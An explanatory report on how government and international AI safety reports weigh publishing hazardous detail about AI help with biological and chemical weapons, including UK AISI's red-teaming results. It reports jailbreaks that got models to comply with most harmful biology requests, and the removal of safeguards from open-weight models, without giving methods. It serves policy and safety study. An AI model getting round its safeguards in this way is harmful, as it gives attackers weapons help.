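# How government and international AI safety reports handle hazardous detail

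## The reports, their authors and what counts as hazardous detail

Since 2023, several governments have tested whether advanced AI systems could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Some of the findings appear in public reports. Ministers, companies and ordinary readers use these reports to judge how large the danger is, but anyone planning an attack can read them too, so report writers have to decide how specific to be.

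### The panel and the two institutes

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration, including the US and China, agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on AI risk, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The review was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

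The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gave technical feedback on a draft of the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also commented. The independent team that wrote the report had "full discretion over its content" and made no policy recommendations. The secretariat has fourteen named staff, nine from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

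The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, often before the developer releases them. The institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It has had ties to the security services since its early days. In 2024 its advisory board included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

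UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That probably affects what it publishes, since a developer unhappy with a report could stop sharing its models.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the new name and a narrower purpose. The center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center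 for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It would also look for foreign influence exerted through adversaries' AI systems. In April 2026, for example, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and NIST publicised the findings.

The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report keeps the older abbreviation. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

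### Borrowed evidence and unpublished results

The International Report's disclaimer describes it as "a synthesis of the existing research". Its writers assess and summarise what companies, academics and governments have already made public. For example, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies ran those tests, so the report's writers could pass on only what the companies had disclosed.

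If the panel leaves a published detail out, the detail stays where the writers found it, and a determined reader can still look it up. The writers do have a choice to make, but a smaller one. A good summary gathers scattered facts in one place and points to the papers that matter, and either could save an attacker some searching. (Treaties and secrecy rules also limit what researchers can study and publish about weapons in the first place.)

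UK AISI and CAISI hold test results that exist nowhere else, except perhaps at the company whose model they tested. For its first two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly with the rest of government and AI companies, as it acknowledged when it released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. By then it had evaluated more than 30 models, but the public received only "a selection of aggregated testing results". Withholding the rest keeps the detail from attackers but also prevents other readers from checking the conclusions.

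The institutes' decisions about what to publish also limit what the panel can include. The International Report can cite a figure once UK AISI has published it, but if UK AISI publishes only a trend, the panel has no figure to cite.

### Terms

*Hazardous detail* is information in a report that could help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack. An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A false claim that a model can design weapons might cause panic, but it would not be an information hazard because it is false. True information can be hazardous even if it contains no technical instructions. For example, an accurate ranking of models could help an attacker choose which one to try.

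A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do, or help with, something seriously harmful. Some resemble written exams, while others give the model software tools and a task to complete. Companies produce some of these tests in partnership with governments. In October 2026, the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models) produced in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that its purpose is to help government agencies determine how risky a model is in chemistry.

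An exam of this kind tests only the model. To find out whether a person gets further with the model than without it, researchers run an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with AI and with a baseline such as internet search alone. Researchers usually split volunteers into two groups at random, so that differences in skill tend to even out, and give both groups the same task.

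Suppose the task is to repair a stopped watch. Of 30 people with an AI system, 18 succeed; of 30 with internet search only, 12 do. The success rates are 60% and 40%, so the uplift is

$$60\% - 40\% = 20 \text{ percentage points}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{60\%}{40\%} = 1.5 \text{ times}.$$

The ratio alone doesn't show how large the difference is. Rates of 3% and 2% would also give a ratio of 1.5, but they differ by only one percentage point. Readers also need the group sizes to judge how certain the result is. With 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 20-point difference runs from roughly −5 to +45 points, so the AI system may not have helped at all.

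Some researchers call any gain in human performance from AI "uplift", while the AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 of uplift "to a malicious actor". CAISI has stopped publishing its results, but it is working on a guide to measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first public draft, invited comments until 22 February 2027 ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI).

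Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they set a *proxy task*, a harmless task that needs similar skills. How much the result shows depends on how closely the two tasks resemble each other. NIST discusses the general problem as construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and warns that claims about an AI system's capabilities often do not match what the benchmark measured. A proxy task is easier to publish than the harmful task because doing it harms no one, but a full description may still reveal which skill the testers regard as the main obstacle.

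The last term is the *expert baseline*, the score that human specialists get on the same test, used for comparison with AI scores. A model that scores 70% is well below the specialists if they score 95%, but well above them if they score 40%. The baseline can vary with which specialists take the test, how much time they have and whether they can look things up.

### A scale for the level of detail

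The scale below ranks kinds of statements from least to most specific, because words such as "high-level" and "detailed" are too loose for comparing reports. It was created for this reference and has no official standing. The example, including its numbers, is invented.

| Level | What the statement gives away | Example: AI and watch repair |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | The field of concern | AI systems can help people repair mechanical watches. |
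| Stage | The part of the process where the help comes | They help most with finding the fault and less with reassembly. |
| Type of task | The kind of work that the testers set | They can identify a fault from a written description of how the watch behaves. |
| Score | How well the system did, ideally beside a baseline | The best system got 72% of such questions right; professional watchmakers averaged 60%. |
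| Test item | An actual question from the test | "A watch has run several minutes fast every day since its owner dropped it. What should the repairer check first?" |
| Instruction | How to do the thing | Open the case, look at the hairspring (the fine coil that sets the pace) through a magnifier, and separate any coils that touch. |

Statements further down the table are generally more useful to someone who wants to repair a watch. The score differs from the others because "72%" contains no information about watches, although it might persuade an amateur that the system is worth consulting. The order can also be wrong. If nearly every amateur fails at the same step, a stage-level sentence that identifies the step may help them more than an easy test question.

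Readers can do very little to check the claim if a report gives only a risk category. If it gives the type of task and the score, another laboratory can build a similar test and see whether it gets a similar score. If it also gives the test items, the laboratory can repeat the original test.

Real statements are often less specific than people expect. The sentence about novices and biological weapons in the 2026 International Report names a risk category and who might benefit, but gives no stage or score. The AI Security Institute's summary of UK AISI's first public results, from May 2024, is only slightly more specific. According to the summary, models could supply knowledge with both good and harmful uses in some domains but struggled in others, and their safeguards could be bypassed by "even basic 'jailbreaks'". These are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse, and the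 summary doesn't include any.

### Three positions

The parties disagree mostly about intermediate levels of detail, since none of them wants anyone to print instructions. UK AISI's public reports describe capabilities through trends and aggregate results but leave out the test questions. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed press accounts that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. If those accounts are right, the administration has favoured keeping results inside government. Researchers outside government who study evaluation methods want the institutes to publish enough for outsiders to check the results. Congress pushed partly in that direction in August 2026, when ABC News reported that it had begun asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

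## What the International AI Safety Report states and omits on biological and chemical weapons

The *International AI Safety Report* series has discussed biological weapons four times. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), covered them in about two pages in May 2024. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had a much longer section. The *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) returned to the subject briefly that October. The most recent discussion is in the 2026 edition.

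Models improved, tests multiplied and the evidence grew over those two years, but the January 2025 edition is probably still the most specific of the four because it gives a model's scores for separate stages of weapons development. None of the four passages contains a test question or a laboratory instruction.

| Version | Highest level of detail on biology | Scores | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
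| May 2024 | Type of task | None | Not assessed |
| January 2025 | Score, broken down by stage | Percentages correct, comparisons with experts | Covered together with biology |
| October 2025 | Score | One comparison with experts | No separate discussion |
| February 2026 | Score | A chart against expert baselines, one comparison with experts | Covered, with less evidence than biology |

### The interim report and the first full edition

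The 2024 report mostly described possibilities. Models could supply scientific knowledge, write experimental protocols and help people work out why an experiment had failed. Bengio suggested that AI might give more people access to expertise and might make it possible to develop worse versions of existing threats. These statements go no further on the scale than the type of task.

The report was vague mostly because there was little evidence to include, rather than out of caution. Few studies had measured whether a model gave a would-be attacker more help than the internet, and their results were mixed. None had tested practical laboratory work. Bengio concluded that general-purpose AI for biology did not present "a clear current threat", though future threats were hard to rule out. The report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks because there was too little scientific work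 on them.

The January 2025 edition, published eight months later, included a chart of test results that OpenAI had released with its o1 model in September 2024. The chart covered six kinds of question. Two were about laboratory work, and four matched stages of obtaining, producing and using a biological weapon. The largest improvement from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, to o1 was on questions about release, the final stage. GPT-4o got 15% of those right, and o1 got 80%.

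Evaluators rated o1's plans above those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, up from 55% for the older GPT-4, although the instructions often lacked important safety information. OpenAI had raised its estimate of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

The edition's text also went through the stages in turn, explaining what AI might contribute to each. A diagram set them out in order.

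These details are specific, but the scores are hard to interpret. The International AI Safety Report notes that details of the tests on production and delivery were unavailable, so it was unclear how well the tests captured the practical difficulties. A score of 80% could mean four right answers out of five or 400 out of 500. Definitions also varied. A "novice" was a member of the public in some evaluations and someone with a bachelor's degree in others, while an "expert" might have a new PhD or decades of experience. Some evaluations did not define the terms. OpenAI had not tested how much o1 helped novices.

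An attacker may be able to use the score for each stage to see where a model is worth consulting, but a scientist could not check the scores without the omitted details.

### The confidential evidence

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report says that key evidence about malicious actors, the technical bottlenecks they face, and AI safety assessments relating to biological weapons remains confidential to prevent misuse. It says more of this evidence is unlikely to be released because some is covered by confidentiality agreements and publication might draw attention to more promising ways of turning biology into a weapon. The report advises policymakers to make decisions with incomplete information and to "integrate classified threat research".

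The bottlenecks matter most for judging risk. If a group has all the materials it needs but its experiments keep failing, a model that is good at troubleshooting removes its main obstacle. The same model, with the same test score, makes little difference to a group that has skilled staff but can't get the materials. To judge how worrying the score is, a minister has to know which of these groups is more like real ones, and that evidence is largely confidential.

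An attacker could use the same evidence, so there is a good reason to keep it out of print.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report cites published histories to name the stages at which past state weapons programmes ran into trouble. These statements are general, and anyone can find them in a library. The report seems to include published history but leave out current intelligence.

Their advice is easier for some governments to follow than for others. A country with a large intelligence service can compare the public report with its own secret assessments. Many of the countries that nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel probably lack such a service, so they have to rely on the public text or on what allies choose to tell them.

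### Legal limits and other obstacles

The 2026 edition has a boxed passage on why biological and chemical risks are hard to assess. The first obstacle Bengio and colleagues describe is legal, since researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties.

The International AI Safety Report names two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ban the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. The treaties bind governments, which apply the bans to individuals through national law. Both allow peaceful and protective research, so a study's purpose matters, as does what its participants do.

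Uplift studies are the hardest case, and researchers use proxy tasks in them partly because of the treaties. The 2026 edition gives making medicines and growing low-risk bacteria as examples. The January 2025 edition states that treaty commitments probably also limit direct tests of AI tools that could design toxins. Research on whether AI could make a pathogen more dangerous is limited by both the treaties and the risk that the altered pathogen escapes.

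The boxed passage cites no national statute, prosecution or legal analysis. It supports the claim that researchers face legal uncertainty, which could be enough to deter a university or its insurers, but it doesn't establish that the law forbids any particular study.

The passage next covers information hazards, and its only citation is for this point. The source is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI companies. The brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: results for the public, results for trusted networks of experts, and results that should stay private. The default is precautionary, so information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence about the effects of sharing it.

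The brief also covers "attention hazards", in which publicity can point attackers towards an approach they had overlooked, even if it contains no technical detail. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Frontier Model Forum takes similar care with its own work, which it publishes only after domain experts have reviewed it.

An international scientific panel therefore relies on the AI industry for its account of information hazards. AI companies have relevant experience because they run many of the tests, but they also have an interest in what counts as hazardous. Bengio and colleagues observed elsewhere in the 2026 edition that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. When a result is missing, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company withheld it for public safety or for its own benefit.

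The last obstacle is classification, which affects data on how states use AI in particular.

These obstacles have different consequences, though they can look the same in the published report. If the law stops a study, the question goes unanswered. If researchers use a proxy task, they answer a slightly different question. If a company or government keeps the results private, the answer exists but the public doesn't have it.

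The International AI Safety Report 2026 came close to acknowledging this in a paragraph on evidence gaps, which said that test results appear with varying levels of detail or are "withheld entirely due to sensitivity concerns". But the report did not name the organisations that withheld results or estimate how many results are missing. It also could not establish whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. Tests usually examine one AI tool at a time, while a real attacker might combine several.

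### What the newer figures contain

The October 2025 update has a short passage on biological risk and none on chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI might soon help people develop biological weapons, but they called the evidence "limited and contested". Many of the studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated. Evaluations had found that AI helped more at some stages than at others, but unlike the January edition, the update doesn't identify those stages.

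The International AI Safety Report states that current models did better than 94% of the specialists who took a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The test drew on knowledge that virologists consider rare. The 2026 edition repeats the figure and names the model, OpenAI's o3.

The 94% figure is a rank, so o3 didn't necessarily get 94% of the questions right. If 100 specialists had taken the test, o3 would have beaten 94 of them, whether by a wide margin or by a question or two. The update's wording is a little more careful than the 2026 edition's because it limits the comparison to experts who took the test. On the scale, the statement gives the type of task and a score with an expert baseline. It includes no questions and doesn't identify which problems the model solved.

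The figure provides some evidence about expertise that people usually gain by working in a laboratory. Written instructions leave out much of that expertise, and the January 2025 report found no published test of how well novices carry out laboratory work with a model's guidance. The virology test only partly fills this gap, because it shows that a model can answer hard practical questions but not whether a novice could follow the answers.

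The 2026 edition also has a chart of several tests that resemble tasks relevant to weapons development. It shows the best AI score on each test over time, as a percentage of the expert baseline:

$$\text{charted value} = \frac{\text{AI system's score}}{\text{experts' score}} \times 100\%.$$

The charted value is the model's score as a percentage of the experts' score. If experts get 40% of the questions right on one hypothetical test and the model gets 50%, the charted value is 125%. If experts get 90% on another and the model gets 81%, the value is 90%. The model looks stronger on the first test even though it scored far higher on the second. The common scale makes it easy to see when models catch up with specialists, but readers can't tell from the charted value alone how hard a test was. By the 2026 edition, the best models had approached or passed the experts on a range of the charted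 tests. The data came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the models.

The report's 2026 edition includes a diagram of the stages of developing a biological weapon, taken from a 2023 publication by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The diagram marks which tasks general-purpose AI could help with and which suit specialised biological tools, but not how hard each task is or how well any model performs it. The 2026 text doesn't repeat the earlier edition's stage-by-stage account, which included scores.

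The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a recent uplift study in which AI systems without relevant safeguards gave "substantial assistance" with proxy tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, compared with using only the internet. The report gives no success rates or group sizes. Earlier uplift studies found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant, but the report says they may have used small, unrepresentative groups of participants. The models they tested also quickly became outdated. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for another study of novices, whose results were not yet available.

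In places, the International AI Safety Report cites a company's decision instead of a test result. OpenAI classed GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" and turned on the matching safeguards for the first time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk. These decisions show that the companies took the risk seriously, but not how close each model came to a threshold. Each company also sets its own thresholds.

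*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a post by an outside reader, describes "a fundamental shift" between the 2025 and 2026 editions. That may be true of what the models could do, but the report's writers changed much less in their willingness to print specifics.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 still covers chemical weapons less thoroughly than biological ones. It acknowledges that chemical evaluations had received less attention, and it includes no chemical counterpart to the virology result or the uplift study. It says that models can provide relevant information and that some design tools could be misused, but it says little about how much, if at all, AI makes a chemical attack easier.

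### Names, failed filters and references

Parts of the 2026 report are more specific than the passage on information hazards suggests. The report names several AI tools that design biological molecules, identifies one as made for creating toxins, and notes that anyone can download it. Nearby, it names a well-known toxin as one for which AI tools can produce modified designs.

Another sentence lists three ways researchers had got past the filters on AI models, describing each in a few words and including no prompts. On the scale, this is closer to naming a type of task than to giving an instruction. But when a method is simple, as in "try the back door", naming it comes close to explaining how to do it.

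Tool names are hard to place on the scale because they contain no method or score, but like references, they can save an attacker a search. The section on biological and chemical risks adds more than 70 entries to the edition's bibliography, including papers on the design tools, the virology test and ways around safeguards. Some of these papers are much more detailed than the sentences that cite them, and many entries include a web address that takes the reader directly to the source.

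The January 2025 edition has similar passages. One describes weaknesses in the checks that suppliers run on synthetic DNA orders, and another names a virus that scientists had altered without AI in earlier research.

The 2026 section explains why researchers hold back evidence, but not how its own writers chose what to name. They probably had the expertise to judge what was safe. The writing group included Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Nicole Wheeler of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who have both published on AI and biosecurity, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The writers may well have considered each name and judged it harmless, but readers have no way of knowing.

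### The case for this much detail

The International AI Safety Report 2026 aims to set out what is known "as concretely as possible" while pointing out the gaps, and it affirms a shared belief in "constructive and transparent scientific discourse". The reason for this approach is what the report calls the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act too early, their measures may not work or may do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A report that gave only risk categories would make the dilemma worse, because policymakers would know that a danger might exist but not where to act.

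The case for publishing specific findings is strongest when governments have a particular decision to make. They could restrict specialised biological tools, require better filters on chatbots, tighten the screening of DNA orders or spend more on detecting outbreaks. To choose between these, they need to know where AI helps and who can get hold of it. The 2026 edition gives figures that are more useful for this than a general warning that biological AI tools carry risks. One study it cites found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the leading tools were both. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools.

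Detail about a weakness can help defenders too. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report describes problems with the screening of DNA orders, then states that an update could enable the software to detect about 97% of the AI-designed sequences in question. A supplier unaware of the weakness would have had no reason to install the update.

The writers could also point out that they were summarising published work and left out test items and instructions, the details most likely to help an attacker directly.

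The case for including detail is strong for scores, stages and figures on how widely tools are available, because a policymaker could act on all of them. It is weaker for the names and the list of failed filters. "AI tools can produce modified designs for known toxins" would have been just as useful to a policymaker without the example, and "Researchers have bypassed the filters in several simple ways" would have made the same point as the list. A specialist who wanted to check either claim could have followed the reference. The names probably add little risk, because the underlying papers are public, but they are also of little use to policymakers.

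### The UN panel's shorter account

A second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first assessment in July 2026. The UN General Assembly set up the 40-member panel in 2025 to report on the evidence without recommending policies. Bengio, who has also helped lead the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

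The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains very little on biological weapons. The executive summary lists biotechnology among the fields in which novices might misuse AI. The security chapter gives biological threats half a sentence, about the help AI might give private actors, and doesn't mention chemical weapons. These passages name only the category of risk and include no stages, tasks or scores. By contrast, a box on cyber capabilities in the same chapter names software products and gives test results.

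The difference in scope is probably the main reason, though caution may have played a part. The page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists seven domains, including agriculture, education, human rights and child safety. The 2026 International Report covers a narrower set of risks, partly to complement the UN's work. The UN panel also plans thematic briefs on fast-moving issues, where it could return to biology.

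The UN panel's report explains more fully why outsiders know so little. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. The report also gives a reason for secrecy that is unrelated to weapons and would apply even to a harmless test. If a test's questions and answers are public, a model may memorise them during training and then score well without having the skill. Researchers increasingly keep their test sets private to prevent this.

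## The UK institute's practice: publish the trend, withhold the test

UK AISI began with a similar concern about tests losing their value once people have seen them. In February 2024, three months after it opened, the institute stated in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it would keep the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It would publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

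"Manipulation" probably refers to developers who might train a model on the questions. The policy covers attackers only indirectly, through its restriction on national security information.

The document included a few early findings, mostly without numbers. UK AISI found that web search and AI models often gave people about the same information. Models could sometimes coach a user through a problem, but they were also frequently wrong. On 101 microbiology questions, models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. UK AISI did not identify the questions or the models.

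### Five models named after colours

The institute published its first technical results on 20 May 2024. It had tested five models already in public use, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (UK AISI, 2024). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said this was the first time it had been able to share some details of its testing with the public, and that the results represented only a small portion of the approach it was developing (Government Technology, *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*).

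The institute wrote more than 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Some were written as a novice might ask them and contained misconceptions that a model had to notice. The institute compared the models with human experts who had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and took up to an hour over each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts, though Yellow gave incomplete answers more often and Green was slightly weaker.

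UK AISI also used another AI model to mark the answers and reported how reliable its marking was. The model rarely passed an answer that human markers had failed (less than 1% of the time). It was less reliable on partly correct answers, where its agreement with human markers was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.8 between human markers. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Details like these help readers judge the results without helping an attacker.

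The colours hid the developers' identities but let readers follow each model across tests. For example, Green, one of the weaker models on the science questions, also had the weakest refusals. It answered up to 28% of the institute's private harmful questions even when no one tried to trick it. Each developer received detailed findings about its own model.

The UK institute has not always anonymised the models it tests. In November and December 2024 the British and American institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the titles on UK AISI's blog name both models.

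### The decision to publish trends

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had two years of results, most of them unpublished. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says AISI went public because AI was developing so fast that people needed "accessible, data-driven insights" to deal with the change. AISI planned to publish regular editions of the report. The government also had political reasons for publishing it. AISI's factsheet says the report would "cut through hype and misinformation" and give the public visible proof of Britain's commitment to responsible AI.

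UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most charts plot scores by release date, with a line that steps up whenever a model beats the previous best. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model and added error bars where it could. It said it aimed to illustrate broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", so it did not label the models or developers.

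UK AISI stated in the introduction that it was withholding details of "high-risk evaluation tasks" to prevent misuse, and in the appendix it said the same about the methodology for them. Neither passage defines "high-risk", so a reader can't tell which tests the rule covers. The emphasis had changed since February 2024, when the institute justified keeping its methods confidential by citing the risk of manipulation.

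### Chemistry and biology, choice by choice

The chemistry and biology results in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) begin with two private question sets, one for each science. Each has more than 280 questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. The report gives human experts' scores, 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and plots the models' scores relative to them. Models overtook the experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry that summer or early autumn.

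UK AISI published no questions, not even from the general knowledge part. One harmless example would have helped readers judge how hard the questions were and how closely they related to weapons. The expert baseline also needs some care, because it included both PhD holders and "equivalent professionals". UK AISI's example of the latter was someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a lot about biological threats but very little about laboratory work.

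In a second test, models with access to web search and other software had to design a piece of DNA on a computer. In the easier version UK AISI told them what to look up, and the best models now do this without error. In the harder version they had to work it out for themselves. The text also identifies a step at which models still fail, and the chart's caption is more specific than the text about the biological material. On the scale, this is a type of task with a score, but it's probably the most revealing passage in the chemistry and biology section because it shows what models still can't help with, although that information dates quickly.

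UK AISI was more guarded about protocols, the written step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. One chart labels the three tasks only as Protocol A (bacteriology), Protocol B (virology) and Protocol C (chemistry). AI graders scored each protocol out of ten for feasibility. A score below five meant the protocol lacked at least one essential component and wouldn't work. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

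A marking scheme shows only whether a protocol looks right, so UK AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. This is among the strongest evidence in the report, because it tests the instructions themselves. But UK AISI didn't state how many protocols it checked, from which fields, or whether any failed. The executive summary also says that AI-written protocols have "been proven feasible", while the main text limits the claim to "select protocols".

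UK AISI labels the chart with letters, but a nearby sentence is more specific. It names the type of virology work for which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group using only the internet. UK AISI evidently judged this name safe to print, which makes it harder to see why the chart needed letters.

Every frontier model that UK AISI now tests beats the experts on written troubleshooting questions. A newer set of questions adds photographs of the kind a confused beginner might take. UK AISI again identified the three tasks by letter and field, two in bacteriology and one in virology, and gave expert scores of 42%, 48% and 64%. In mid-2025 a model beat the experts on two of the three for the first time. Here UK AISI does give examples of the problems, such as contamination and equipment readings that a beginner might misinterpret. These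 problems are routine in any teaching laboratory, and readers can learn much more about the test from them than from its scores.

UK AISI has published the least evidence for the claim that matters most for policy. It reported that in its "internal studies", novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It didn't give the number of participants, the success rate, the tasks or the results of any comparison group, so readers can't work out how much the model helped. The link between heavier use and success is also weak evidence, since more diligent people may have both asked more questions and worked more carefully. UK AISI said it hoped to release more of its laboratory results later. Researchers outside government have been more open about a similar trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed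 its transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models often gave novices incorrect advice.

The section ends by mentioning tests without giving their results. UK AISI continues to assess other capabilities relevant to chemical and biological misuse, and it checks models against the risk thresholds that companies set for themselves. It does not disclose in that section whether any model crossed a threshold.

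### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI also tests safeguards, the measures companies use to stop a model from giving harmful help. Its staff pose as attackers and look for "universal jailbreaks", which work across many kinds of harmful request. They have found at least one in every system they have tested.

The best-known result compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in Model A, which then complied with 98% of the harmful requests about biology. Model B took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. That is at least 42 times as long, which UK AISI rounded to 40. UK AISI published the times, the success rates and whether each attack was new, but left out both methods and the requests.

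The comparison is useful to policymakers because it shows that a determined company can make its model much harder to abuse. But the chart presents the difference as an increase "over 6 months", and two systems can't establish a trend. The anonymity also makes the increase hard to assess, because UK AISI didn't state whether the same company made both models. If one company did, the result shows that its defences improved, but if two did, it may mainly show that one of them took more care. UK AISI itself found that recent systems vary widely, and that some still fall to basic, widely available attacks while others take specialists many hours to break.

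UK AISI did name companies when it described their defences. In the same passage, it credits a training technique from OpenAI and a monitoring system from Anthropic as examples of what led to the progress. It does not identify whose safeguards failed in ten minutes.

Some of the other findings contain no method but could still help an attacker decide where to look: biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, other kinds of harmful request are often much easier to get through, and people can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Policymakers need to know this, and publishing it probably adds little danger, because anyone who experiments with several models would soon notice the same things.

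UK AISI also cautioned that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answer was correct or that a novice could use it. In the 2024 tests, it had checked correctness by asking the models harmless questions on similar subjects before and after an attack, and the quality of the answers did not fall substantially. The 2024 post also gave more detail about the attacks, including their general form and an illustration of a simple one, while the 2025 report gives only the effort they took. UK AISI still publishes on attacks, and in February 2026 it announced on its blog an automated technique for defeating the best-defended systems.

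### Which reasons explain which omissions

UK AISI may leave details out to prevent misuse, to respect its agreements with companies, or to keep its tests usable. It hasn't said which reason applies to which omission, so the entries in this table are inferences.

| Omission | Prevents misuse | Respects agreements with companies | Keeps tests usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Partly | No | Yes |
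| Protocol tasks and marking criteria | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack methods | Yes | Partly | No |
| Names of models that fell to attacks | Yes | Probably | No |
| Names of models in the science charts | Slightly | Probably | No |
| Results against companies' own thresholds | Slightly | Probably | No |
| Number of protocols checked in a laboratory, and how many worked | No | No | No |
| Size and success rates of the novice studies | Slightly | No | No |

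The misuse argument is strongest for the protocols. A marking scheme that lists every essential component of a hazardous procedure is close to a set of instructions, and a good answer would be one. Attack methods are similar, at least until the company has fixed the vulnerability. The argument is weaker for Model A because the vulnerability was already public, but naming the model would still have shown people where to exploit it.

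The risk of misuse doesn't explain nearly as well why the institute withholds its science questions. Many of them test ordinary knowledge, and a question on photosynthesis, say, wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. The risk that models memorise the answers is a more convincing reason. UK AISI also needs the same questions to work for years if it wants to compare a model from 2022 with one from 2025. In 2024 it checked for memorisation by writing ten private cyber challenges, and models did about as well on these as on public ones. Leaked answers therefore probably hadn't inflated the public scores much, although ten challenges is a small sample. The concern is reasonable, but the institute could still publish a few old questions that it no longer uses.

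Agreements with companies probably explain much of the anonymity, but the evidence is indirect. The 2024 policy restricts proprietary information, and companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily. Still, UK AISI has never published a term that forbids it to name a model, and it has named many. In the Trends Report, it says it wanted to show the overall trend without ranking anyone. That may be sincere, and a ranking could also help an attacker choose a model. But anonymity also suits the companies, and a reader can't separate these motives. It may not be very effective either, because the charts plot scores by release date and people who follow the industry can probably guess some of the names.

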